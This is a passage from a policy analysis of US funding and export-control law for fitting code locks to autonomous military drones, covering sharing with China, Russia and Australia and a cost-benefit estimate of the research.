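Meanwhile the department asked to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys autonomous systems, from $226 million to $54.6 billion. All but $1 billion of this is mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide in a law separate from the annual defence appropriation. It is part of the $350 billion in mandatory funding that the Department of War (2026) requested. If Congress refuses the mandatory funding, the group's budget will still more than quadruple.

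### What the nuclear laboratories could add

Engineers at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, design the locks inside American nuclear warheads, and its non-proliferation researchers develop ways to detect secret nuclear tests and smuggled material. NNSA spends several hundred million dollars a year on the non-proliferation research alone, but no public programme appears to apply either kind of expertise to keeping armed drones out of the wrong hands.

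The engineers who design nuclear locks would be the most useful, but their knowledge is among the hardest to share. The Department of Energy puts details of how the locks work in one category of secrets, Sigma 15, and information about how someone might misuse a nuclear weapon in another, Sigma 14. Engineers who moved from warheads to drones would have to keep both kinds of secret out of any public design.

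The two departments already share a budget for non-nuclear munitions, which funds the laboratories' work on subjects such as explosives and fuzes. The Pentagon's share rose from $19.2 million in 2025 to $33.6 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $45.4 million. A project on locks would fit well in this budget, since a fuze controls when a warhead explodes and a launch lock has to prevent it from exploding without the right code. The project would need money and a decision from the departments, but not a new organisation.

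### Sending a lock to China

If the United States published a standard for a code lock and the Chinese navy asked for help fitting it to unmanned boats, American law would treat the document, the advice and the equipment very differently.

The US government can choose to publish the standard without a licence for each country that might read it. The State Department's arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), control the technical data needed to design, build or operate a weapon, but they exclude information in the public domain and general principles taught in universities. A government document enters the public domain once the responsible department approves it for unlimited release. Reviewers would first check the standard for secrets, and the secretary of defense can withhold even unclassified data if it has a military use.

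University researchers are also largely free to share their work if they intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions. But this exemption did not protect John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor who worked on an Air Force project to control drones with electrically charged gas. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data from the project, and took some of it to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison.

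The law is much stricter if the admiral asks an American engineer for advice. Helping a foreigner design, test or modify a weapon is a "defense service", which needs the State Department's approval even if everything the engineer says is already public. An engineer can explain in a public lecture how a code lock works, but she needs a licence to tell the admiral's staff where to put it in their boat. The same rule would cover negative guidance of the kind American scientists gave the French in the 1970s, because answering "yes" or "no" about a real weapon is still assistance.

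She would almost certainly not get the licence. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for exports to certain countries, including China. In February 1990, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress also suspended licences to export weapons and related equipment to China. A president can lift that suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest, and several presidents did this for satellites due to be launched on Chinese rockets.

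Meetings between American and Chinese officers must comply with section 1201 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2000. Congress passed the act in 1999, a few months after the Cox report was published. Section 1201 forbids the secretary of defense to authorise contacts with China's armed forces that would create a security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include advanced American capabilities, transfers of military technology, restricted information and access to the Pentagon's laboratories. The section exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work.

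Section 1201 lets the secretary judge what is inappropriate. He could probably let officers discuss a published standard or agree on how to report an accident at sea, since neither would reveal secrets to the Chinese. He would find it much harder to defend a discussion of how American locks fail in the cold.

The section covers the armed forces, so the Department of Energy's engineers face separate rules. Since April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea may enter only the public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, unless they are permanent residents of the United States or the department grants a waiver. Each Chinese weapons scientist on the February 1994 tour would now need a waiver. The Atomic Energy Act would also restrict any advice that drew on the design of nuclear locks, even if the advice were for a harmless drone.

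Equipment is the hardest to send. Exporting a lock chip made for an American weapon would require a licence under the ITAR, which the State Department would refuse. The Commerce Department's rules for ordinary commercial chips are looser, but even some widely sold encryption products need a licence if the exporter knows they are for the Chinese military.

These laws fit the controls reasonably well. The five controls that seem safest to share, such as the two-person rule and the code scheme, can all go into a public document. Sharing tamper-resistant housings and testing methods would reveal more, and would require advice or equipment that the law blocks. The main loss is that American specialists could not tell the Chinese if they had installed a good lock incorrectly.

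A president could remove many of the obstacles by lifting the 1990 suspension, ordering exceptions to the State Department's policy, and having the cabinet approve meetings and visits. But Congress could respond by withholding money or passing stricter limits, as it did in 1999.

### Russia and Australia

Russia, like China, could read the published standard. But on 18 March 2021, following the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the State Department added Russia to its list of countries that are normally refused arms exports. The commission had suggested sharing controls with Russia less than three weeks earlier, and the listing began to close the legal route that the commissioners may have had in mind.

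Since 2014 Congress has also restricted spending on military cooperation with Russia, and it has repeatedly renewed the limit. The secretary of defense can waive it for national security reasons. The Department of Energy's appropriations have similarly barred its non-proliferation programme from signing new contracts with Russia without a waiver. A project like TOBOS, the Russian warhead-monitoring system, would need waivers from both departments and a new agreement to replace the one that expired.

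Sharing controls with Australia would be much easier. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the United States, Australia and Britain have been able to exchange many weapons and technical data without individual licences. An American engineer could advise an approved Australian company on where to put a code lock. But when the exemption began, it excluded some technologies, including anti-tamper measures made at the American government's direction. Even a close ally would therefore need separate permission to learn how the protective housing worked. Other allies would usually need a licence even for advice, though the State Department routinely approves such agreements.

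### Is the research worth paying for if nobody shares it?

The American armed forces have reason to want better controls on their autonomous weapons, whether or not the United States shares those controls with other states. The hard part is deciding how much the controls are worth compared with buying more drones.

Suppose a research team of 20 engineers costs $8 million a year, and prototypes and field trials cost another $7 million a year. Five years of work would cost $75 million. Fitting the lock to 100,000 drones at $200 each would add $20 million. The total of $95 million would buy about 3,170 more drones at $30,000 apiece. If the lock also wrongly blocked 1% of launches, the armed forces would lose the use of another 1,000 drones.

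If we again assume that a captured drone does as much harm as a friendly one does good, the lock must keep the enemy from using about 4,200 drones, or 4.2% of the fleet, to be worth its cost. That is a lot for weapons that mostly sit in guarded depots, but perhaps not in a war where an army abandons its stores as it retreats. The calculation also leaves out the political damage if a militia used an American drone to attack a crowded market, which could far outweigh the price of the drone.

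With a million drones, the research and the locks would cost $275 million, and the share needed would fall to about 1.9%. Wrong refusals would then account for more than half of the burden. If better research halved the refusal rate to 0.5%, the forces would regain 5,000 launches worth $150 million, twice the cost of the research programme. That saving is the best military argument for the research. Engineers already know how to check a code, but they know much less about making a lock that tired soldiers can open every time.

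If the Pentagon simply required a lock in its contracts and twenty manufacturers each designed their own, soldiers would have to learn twenty procedures and testers would have to look for mistakes in all of them. A common design would avoid this, as long as someone tests it very thoroughly, because a mistake in it would affect the whole fleet. For a single product, leaving the design to the manufacturer might be the cheapest solution. The maker of the Ukrainian TFL-1 module apparently fitted a lock without a government research programme.

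Skilled people may be a tighter limit than money. The U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* (2006) counted about eight recognised anti-tamper experts in the Department of Defense and projected a need for about 40 by 2007. The number of experts is surely higher now, but one who spends five years on a drone lock cannot also check a missile's protection during that time. The laboratories could ease the shortage by hiring engineers from banks and phone makers, who have more experience with cheap locks used by millions of people.

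Research on locks also competes with testing for money. The proposed cut to the independent testing office is about $224 million, nearly fifteen times the $15 million a year that the imagined research team would cost. If Congress had only $15 million to spend on making autonomous weapons safer, it should probably spend it on testing, because locks don't prevent malfunctions. But Congress can afford both, since $15 million is 1.5% of the ordinary part of the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and less than 0.03% of the whole request.
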